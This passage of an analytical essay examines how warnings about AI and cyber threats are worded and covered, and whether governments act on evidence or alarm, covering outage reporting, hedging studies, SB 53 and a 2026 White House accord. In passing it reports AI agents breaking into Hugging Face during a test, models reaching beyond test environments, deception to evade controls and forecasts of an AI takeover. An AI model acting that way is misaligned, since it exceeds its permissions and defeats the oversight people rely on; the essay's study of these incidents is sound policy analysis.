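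That defence justifies asking the question, but not quoting the most exciting answer without saying how likely it is. Politico did better by asking whether AI was involved and then reporting what experts thought most probable. Three weeks after the attack, Euronews' *Why are supermarket freezers being hacked across Europe?* (2026) ended its headline with "and could AI make it worse?" That is a fair question about the future, but someone scrolling past it could easily conclude that AI had already contributed to the hacking.

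The AI paragraphs may also have drawn attention away from practical advice. A hospital pharmacy with the same controllers needed to know to disconnect them from the internet or replace the unsupported ones. About two months earlier, Claroty's August report had given the public the kind of checkable warning that sceptics ask for, although the reports do not establish whether the attackers used the flaws Claroty had found.

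Researchers could measure the effect of "unclear" fairly cheaply. They would give each reader one of four versions of the freezer story: without AI, with "it was unclear whether the attack involved AI", with the same words followed by the experts' view that traditional methods were more likely, or with an explicit figure such as "less than 5%". Each reader would estimate the chance that AI was involved, once right away and again a week later. If answers typically vary by about 25 percentage points, roughly 400 readers per version would be enough to detect a five-point difference between versions.

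### The November outages

A month after the freezers, a series of failures raised the same question, though no attacker was involved. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. On 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network halted flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the NSA all had trouble on 17 November.

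Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and most of the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". The headline is accurate, but its "and" could lead readers to connect the outages to AI.

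The headline of Mathis (2026) in The Week, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, assumes that AI drives the outages, so even a reader who answers "no" has accepted that claim. The article itself is more careful. Mathis mentions "unproven theories" about hackers and a commentator's view that the cluster of outages was probably a "lumpy coincidence". The article also cites experts who attributed most of the failures to companies fixing flaws that AI had found.

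That last explanation shows how many different things "AI-driven" can mean.

| What "AI-driven outage" could mean | Evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents, or criminals using AI, attacked the systems | None, according to the government and the companies |
| A company's own AI caused the failure | Microsoft ruled this out for its outage |
| Staff were patching flaws that AI had found | The director of national intelligence blamed this for the NSA's outage |
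| Demand from AI services overloaded old infrastructure | A London professor's concern about the future, not tied to any of these outages |

Only the third has much support, and mostly for one outage. The director, Jay Clayton, said systems had failed to "come back up" after patches for PHP, a programming language behind many websites, in which AI had helped find serious flaws. In explaining the other outages, the companies mention updates and bugs but don't say whether AI had found the flaws being fixed, if there were any. The claim that AI-inspired patches caused *most* of the failures goes beyond what the companies have said publicly.

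The Associated Press story that Grantham-Philips and colleagues published on 19 November opened by listing problems with email, banking and flights. By 29 November, the list also included a cyberattack on an unclassified system at the CIA. The attack was real and newsworthy, and the text made clear that it was separate. But it now appeared in a list of malfunctions under an unchanged headline about outages and AI, and someone who read only the opening could have concluded that hackers had caused the rest. This can happen without any intent to conflate events, because updating a popular story is quicker than writing a new one.

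The reporters have a better defence here than in the freezer case. The patches made AI part of the story, and conspiracy theories were already spreading. Grantham-Philips and colleagues put the official denial near the top and named its source.

Even so, the vague link between AI and outages could do practical harm. On 17 November, the day the NSA's network went down, CISA urged organisations to install a patch for Java, another widely used language, after a start-up had used AI to help find a flaw in it. A hospital manager who had read that patches were crashing banks and airports might well have decided to wait a few weeks, leaving the hospital unprotected against a publicly known flaw. A manager who read a more precise headline, such as "Rush to fix flaws found by AI took NSA network offline", would at least know to test the patch on one machine and then install it quickly.

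### What readers make of "likely" and "unlikely"

Some hedges do reach readers, who then have to interpret them. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) gave more than 10,000 people in 24 countries sentences from the climate panel's reports containing phrases such as "very likely" and "unlikely". Participants estimated the probability that each phrase was intended to convey.

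Readers' answers were consistently too close to 50%. They took "very likely" to mean something less likely than the panel had defined, and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. One group could consult a table of the definitions and still made this error. A group that saw the range beside the phrase, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished the phrases better. The pattern was much the same in 17 languages.

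In security warnings, this error mostly adds alarm, because forecasts of disaster usually concern low probabilities. Suppose the NCSC gives an attack a "remote chance", which on its scale means up to 5%, and a hospital board takes that as 15%. Under the cost-loss rule, with a threshold of 4.9%, the board would pay for protection that the true figure barely justifies or doesn't justify at all. A board that read "almost certain" as 75% would make the opposite error but would still act, since 75% is also far above the threshold. An agency that already has an official scale can easily remedy this by printing the range in the sentence every time, which also makes the range harder for a journalist to leave out.

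### Whether hedging costs trust

Some officials and executives fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look weak. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers saw figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

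Readers noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a range or in words. Their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. This supports people who want warnings to include a range, but they also recommend explicit statements such as "we have low confidence", which could slightly reduce trust.

The experiments also concerned present facts with fairly narrow ranges, and honest ranges for AI forecasts are far wider. The two estimates of an AI botnet given earlier were about 1% and 23%, and readers who saw that spread might reasonably decide that the forecasters knew nothing. We don't know whether they would then trust the forecasters less or simply prepare less.

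Who does the hedging also matters. Jensen (2008), in *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research*, gave 601 students news articles about cancer studies. Some articles included a study's limitations, attributed either to the study's own scientists or to outsiders. Students trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the limitations were attributed to the study's own scientists.

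In the coverage of Amodei's forecast, the most quotable doubts came from critics such as Ciaran Martin. If Jensen's result applies, Amodei would have gained more trust by explaining in the same paragraph why the takeover might not happen. Anthropic came closer to this in its later post on self-copying models, where it treated its laboratory result as an upper limit. But Jensen's result comes from students judging cancer researchers, whom they had little reason to suspect of a sales motive, and readers of AI companies' warnings often have more reason to suspect one. Some might see an admitted weakness as honesty, and others as a company protecting itself against a false alarm.

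*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) sorts experiments by kind of uncertainty, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict. Disagreement among experts tended to have bad effects, such as less trust or less belief in the finding. Quantified error ranges and probabilities usually did no harm and sometimes helped.

News about AI threats often reports that experts disagree but rarely gives the range of their estimates. Live Science's headline on the 2025 espionage campaign described experts as "divided", although they differed mainly over how much of the work Claude had done by itself. A reporter could have asked each expert to estimate that share as a percentage, then printed the lowest and highest figures to show readers how far apart the experts were.

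### Risk messages that lower trust without improving judgment

The closest experiment to a warning about AI is a study of chatbots and health. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. The comparison group saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other four saw a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example conversation. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, and two of the groups also saw cards explaining why chatbots make such errors. Everyone then read the same five health conversations and answered questions about trust.

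Average trust in chatbots for health information was 3.13 out of 5 in the comparison group and 2.73 among people who had seen any of the cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining why errors occur may have lowered it slightly more, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, but confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Confidence was higher with the cards than without among people who had done better on two questions about AI, and lower among people who disliked analytical thinking. These subgroup results came from fifteen exploratory tests, so one or two could be due to chance.

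Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, and the experiment did not test people's decisions. People who trust chatbots less for everything may ignore good answers along with bad ones. Trust did at least fall selectively. After the cards, people's preference for chatbots over ordinary web searches weakened for medical questions and help with impairments, but not for emotional companionship.

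Reading ten newspaper stories about AI attacks could likewise leave someone more suspicious of AI in general, including the tools that help defenders find flaws, with no better idea of which warnings to act on. This is a guess from one experiment about a different risk. The cards were also far more detailed than a headline, and participants had to stay on each one for at least five seconds.

None of these experiments on uncertain wording used a cybersecurity warning. Their participants were students or members of the public, who mostly gave their opinions within minutes of reading. The managers who decide whether a hospital replaces an old program may discuss a warning for weeks, and they have some practice with risk. A useful start would be to give several hundred of them the NCSC's judgment that fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely to 2027". Some would see only the word "unlikely",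 some the word with "25% to 35%", and some the range with a note on the quality of the evidence. Researchers would ask each manager how much of a fixed budget to spend on preparing for such an attack, then ask again a month later, when most would probably have forgotten the exact wording.

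## Whether governments respond to evidence or to alarm

Governments can make every hospital patch its systems or every AI company report its accidents, so people who warn about AI often want to persuade officials more than the public. It is hard to show that a warning caused the policies that followed it, because officials may already have drafted them. The best-documented attacks also tend to get the most news coverage, which makes it hard to tell whether officials responded to the evidence or to the alarm.

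### A film, a worm and a speech

In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of American cyber conflict, Reagan asked his top general a few days later whether this could really happen. A week later the general reported that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that put the NSA in charge of protecting sensitive government computers.

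WarGames probably explains why Reagan asked about computer security, but it explains much less of the content of NSDD-145, the directive he signed. NSDD-145 replaced a directive President Carter had issued in 1977 on protecting government communications. Its public text asserts that foreign nations were extensively using technology to exploit electronic systems, but gives no example. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had described the danger in 1967, sixteen years before a film whose screenwriters had consulted him got a president's attention. In 1987 Congress scaled the directive back by giving responsibility for civilian systems to another agency, partly because members did not want the NSA overseeing civilian data.

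The Morris worm is a clearer case. On 2 November 1988, a graduate student released a program that copied itself across the early internet and slowed many machines to a halt. Researchers struggled to coordinate a response because some had disconnected from the network they used to contact one another. On 6 December, 34 days later, the Pentagon's research agency announced the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. The speed of the decision and the close match between the failure and the remedy are good evidence that the worm caused it. Officials did not need an accurate count of the damage. According to the programmer Paul Graham, the usual figure of 6,000 infected machines came from a guess that the network had 60,000 computers and the worm had reached a tenth of them.

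Leon Panetta gave his "cyber Pearl Harbor" speech in October 2012, between two Senate votes on a bill he supported that would have set security standards for critical infrastructure. The bill needed 60 votes to advance and got 52 in August and 51 in November. President Obama signed an executive order on the same subject in February 2013, but his homeland security secretary had told senators the month before the speech that the order was nearly complete. The order's opening sentence cites "repeated cyber intrusions into critical infrastructure" rather than a coming catastrophe. The speech may have helped prepare the public for the order, but it did not rescue the bill.

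In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that supplied nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. Within three weeks the US government, which had relied on voluntary guidance for years, ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Congress passed a wider reporting law the following March, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine a few weeks earlier may have mattered as much as the pipeline attack.

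The Colonial Pipeline attack and the Morris worm were both documented, and both caused great alarm. Drivers queued for petrol in several states after the pipeline attack, and the worm made the front pages. We can't tell from such cases whether officials responded to the evidence or to the alarm.

### Separating coverage from seriousness

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) studied about 5,000 disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002. The American government was less likely to send relief when a disaster happened during the Olympics or other big news events, which left less room for it in the news. These events do not change how severe a disaster is, so the difference is strong evidence that coverage itself affects what the government does.

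Evidence can also influence officials. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021) randomly chose some Brazilian mayors to hear about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their towns became about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But reminder letters are cheap, and a mayor can introduce them without defeating an industry lobby, which makes them far more like a patch notice than a law on AI.

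Alarm could also influence governments through voters. Gross, Canetti and Vashdi (2017), in *Cyberterrorism*, showed Israelis simulated news reports of cyberattacks. Even reports of attacks that killed nobody made viewers more anxious. The more threatened people felt, the more they supported internet surveillance, regulation of businesses and military retaliation. That last result is a correlation, because researchers can randomly assign which video people watch but not how threatened they feel.

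Later experiments found that public reactions depend on whether an attack is lethal. Snider, Shandler and colleagues showed 1,022 Israelis simulated reports of cyberattacks (*Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, 2021). Those who saw a lethal attack tended to want the government to alert citizens to attacks, while those who saw a non-lethal one leaned towards government oversight. Shandler, Gross and colleagues tested 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel (*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, 2022). Only lethal cyberattacks produced strong support for striking back, and anger explained this better than fear did.

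None of the attacks in these clips had happened, so a vivid story can change what people want from government even when it isn't based on a real attack. However, the experiments did not compare a documented attack with a speculative one, and people gave their opinions soon after watching a video. A legislator deciding how to vote months later also hears from companies, colleagues and lawyers.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

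Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that policy should reflect scientific understanding rather than hype. They also want policy to produce evidence, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release and by protecting independent researchers who look for faults. They accept that elections, economic interests and the media will also shape policy.

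Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the main objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence, but think that too high a standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose which of their own findings to disclose, and harms that are easy to measure get more study than others. An unprecedented harm has no record, so a government that acts only on documented threats would ignore it. Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

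Some past requests for evidence were insincere, but that doesn't show that this one is. Officials might have saved a great deal of money by demanding better evidence about Y2K. The two papers also agree about what to do next. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulators, such as independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and nearly all would help governments learn about AI before deciding whether to restrict it.

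The cost-loss rule helps to explain why reporting rules need less proof than restrictions. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI disaster would do £10 billion of damage. A reporting rule that costs £5 million and would avoid 5% of that loss, or £500 million, is worth having if the chance of disaster is above 1%. A restriction that costs £1 billion and would avoid half the loss is worth having only if the chance is above 20%. Somebody who thinks the chance is about 5% should support the reporting rule and oppose the restriction. A government can reasonably ask for strong evidence before it restricts a technology and much weaker evidence before it starts to keep records.

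### California's reporting law

California came close to testing whether governments respond to evidence or to alarm. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. He agreed that the state could not wait for a disaster before acting, but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose findings draw on that report.

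California's government seems to have waited for evidence and then acted on it. But SB 53 required less than SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed it, so Newsom may have signed it because it was easier to accept. We can fairly credit the experts' report for the law's emphasis on transparency, but we can't tell whether SB 1047 would have become law with the same report to support it.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that doesn't name the companies. Incident reports would otherwise be voluntary, so the law creates evidence that could support later warnings.

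The law's definition of an incident is narrow, though. Theft of model files and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test and hurt nobody, so lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. This exemption protects companies' secrets but leaves outsiders with only the summary.

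### From the June order to the White House accord

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up classified tests of AI models and a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws. Fortune (2026) treated the order as a reversal for Trump. It came eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and a clearinghouse is a sensible response to thousands of new software flaws, so this may be a case of evidence moving policy.

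Outsiders can't confirm that, because the tests are classified. The voluntary framework for reviewing new models was confidential too. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), released by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. A government may respond well to evidence it keeps secret, but others can't learn from its example.

The next measure followed a louder campaign. By 6 August OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, announced his resignation in a thread that drew 173 million views within weeks, and on 12 September Amodei forecast an internet takeover. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, also endorsed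 finding ways to pace AI development. It cites polling in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: companies should control and monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Under one clause, they should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The clause mentions no incident, but Mascellino connects it to the disclosures by three of the signatories.

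The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, saw it as making self-regulation Washington's response to a series of safety failures. The warnings may therefore have helped produce a weak measure that made a stronger one less likely. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both described it as a start.

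Comparing what Amodei asked for in September with what followed gives a rough idea of his influence.

| What Amodei asked for | What followed by early October | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's | The accord's independent auditor or evaluator | Any means of enforcement |
| Governments and industry to govern the pace of AI | Regular meetings on standards and best practices | Any limit on the pace |
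| Coordination with China on safety, while keeping export controls | A channel for reporting AI incidents and a planned dialogue | Agreed safety rules |

The accord deals mostly with failures that companies had already recorded, such as models that hacked outsiders. It does not limit the speed of development, which was the main request of the people who warned most loudly. Their warnings may have affected when the White House acted, while the documented incidents may have affected what it asked for. The timing fits this explanation, as the accord came 54 days after 6 August and 21 days after Coxon's resignation.

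But timing is poor evidence of influence in a year with so many warnings and policy steps. Suppose the White House takes four important steps on AI in a year, at random times. The chance that at least one falls within three weeks after any given warning is 1 − (1 − 21/365)⁴, or about 21%. With several famous warnings in 2026, someone was likely to get credit for a step that followed their warning by coincidence. The documented evidence also kept growing, with Anthropic reporting a fourth incident in September.

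On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. Duball calls the accord a stopgap while Congress remains at an impasse (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The House speaker, Mike Johnson, blamed the impasse on "elusive" consensus and said technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Evidence can go out of date before legislators agree how to act on it, which is a reason to pass general reporting rules early.

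### The incident hotline

On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the United States announced a "communication channel" with China for AI incidents, and China confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both governments' announcements. The quoted passages mention exchanging views on AI's "risks and benefits" but cite no incident or forecast. According to the article, the agreement came after weeks of calls for stricter regulation.

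The channel could plausibly have come from a wider effort to stabilize relations between China and the United States, without those calls playing a part. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw such steps as an attempt to make the stability between the two leaders more durable. Governments usually prepare state visits for months, so officials could well have begun work on the channel before September. Records of the negotiations would show when somebody first proposed it. A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) suggested the meeting had not changed Trump's general view of cooperation.

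Trump's remarks make it even harder to credit the loudest warnings for government action. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) notes that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. But on 4 October, Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reported a new group that included the vice-president and the treasury secretary. A president who dismisses a warning may still want to look prepared for it.

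### The backlash

Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that attacked people who warned about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling AI safety a "doomer cult", tying it to the "woke left" or criticising METR. Each became much more common right after Coxon's resignation. Around the same time, Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

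Many of the accounts had links to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, and Johnston suspects a coordinated campaign. He concedes that well-funded groups promote AI safety too, and that some of the critics had no known industry ties. Johnston founded a group that campaigns against AI companies' lapses. He searched for accounts pushing the attacks, so his collection can show when they posted but not how many people agreed with them. People with similar interests could also post at the same time without a plan because they are reacting to the same news.

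The timing suggests that loud warnings mobilise opponents as well as supporters. Amodei had blamed earlier alarmists for a backlash, and his own essay probably added to this one. It could do serious harm if politicians come to treat even well-documented concerns about AI as partisan. But we don't know what would have happened in September if the warnings had been quieter. Industry groups were already opposing regulation, and they might have won more easily if voters had paid no attention.

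The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, agreed that lawmakers were right to worry about the breaches at AI companies, but asked them to base any rules on established security practice (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026, *EFF to Lawmakers*). A legislator could accept that advice without deciding whether a swarm could take over the internet. Team Human, a new movement, instead wanted an international agreement to slow AI down. The Center for AI Safety covered both the movement and the accord in its October newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The law that Amodei proposed in November would combine limits on speed with risk assessments and audits.

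### Comparing laws by the evidence behind them

Researchers could look beyond famous cases by comparing every bill, order and regulation on computer security or AI from several countries since the 1980s, including those that failed. One team would grade the evidence in the official texts and committee reports as a documented incident, a test, a forecast or none. Another team, without seeing those grades, would count the news stories in the three months before each decision.

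Suppose they found 400 proposals, with these invented results.

| | Little coverage | Heavy coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast or no evidence | 10 of 100 passed | 25 of 100 passed |
| Documented incident or test | 20 of 100 passed | 35 of 100 passed |

In this example, heavy coverage adds 15 percentage points to the chance of passing, and good evidence adds 10. Governments would be responding to both, but somewhat more to coverage. Serious incidents attract both evidence and reporters, so researchers would also need to follow Eisensee and Strömberg and compare similar incidents, only some of which had to compete with an election or the Olympics for attention.

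An official text can also cite evidence that officials found after they had made up their minds. Dated drafts would help to show when this happened. If a reporting rule appears in a draft written before the incident that its preamble cites, the incident may have helped to pass the rule but was not the original reason for it. The researchers should also record how strict each measure was and whether it stayed in force, because a government may respond to an alarming warning quickly but only with a voluntary pledge, and take longer to pass a law in response to a documented one.

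California's law will soon allow a smaller test. Its first summary of incidents is due in 2027, and legislators in other states will be writing AI bills before and after it appears. Researchers could check how many of the later bills cite the summary, and whether those bills pass more often than similar ones that cite only forecasts.
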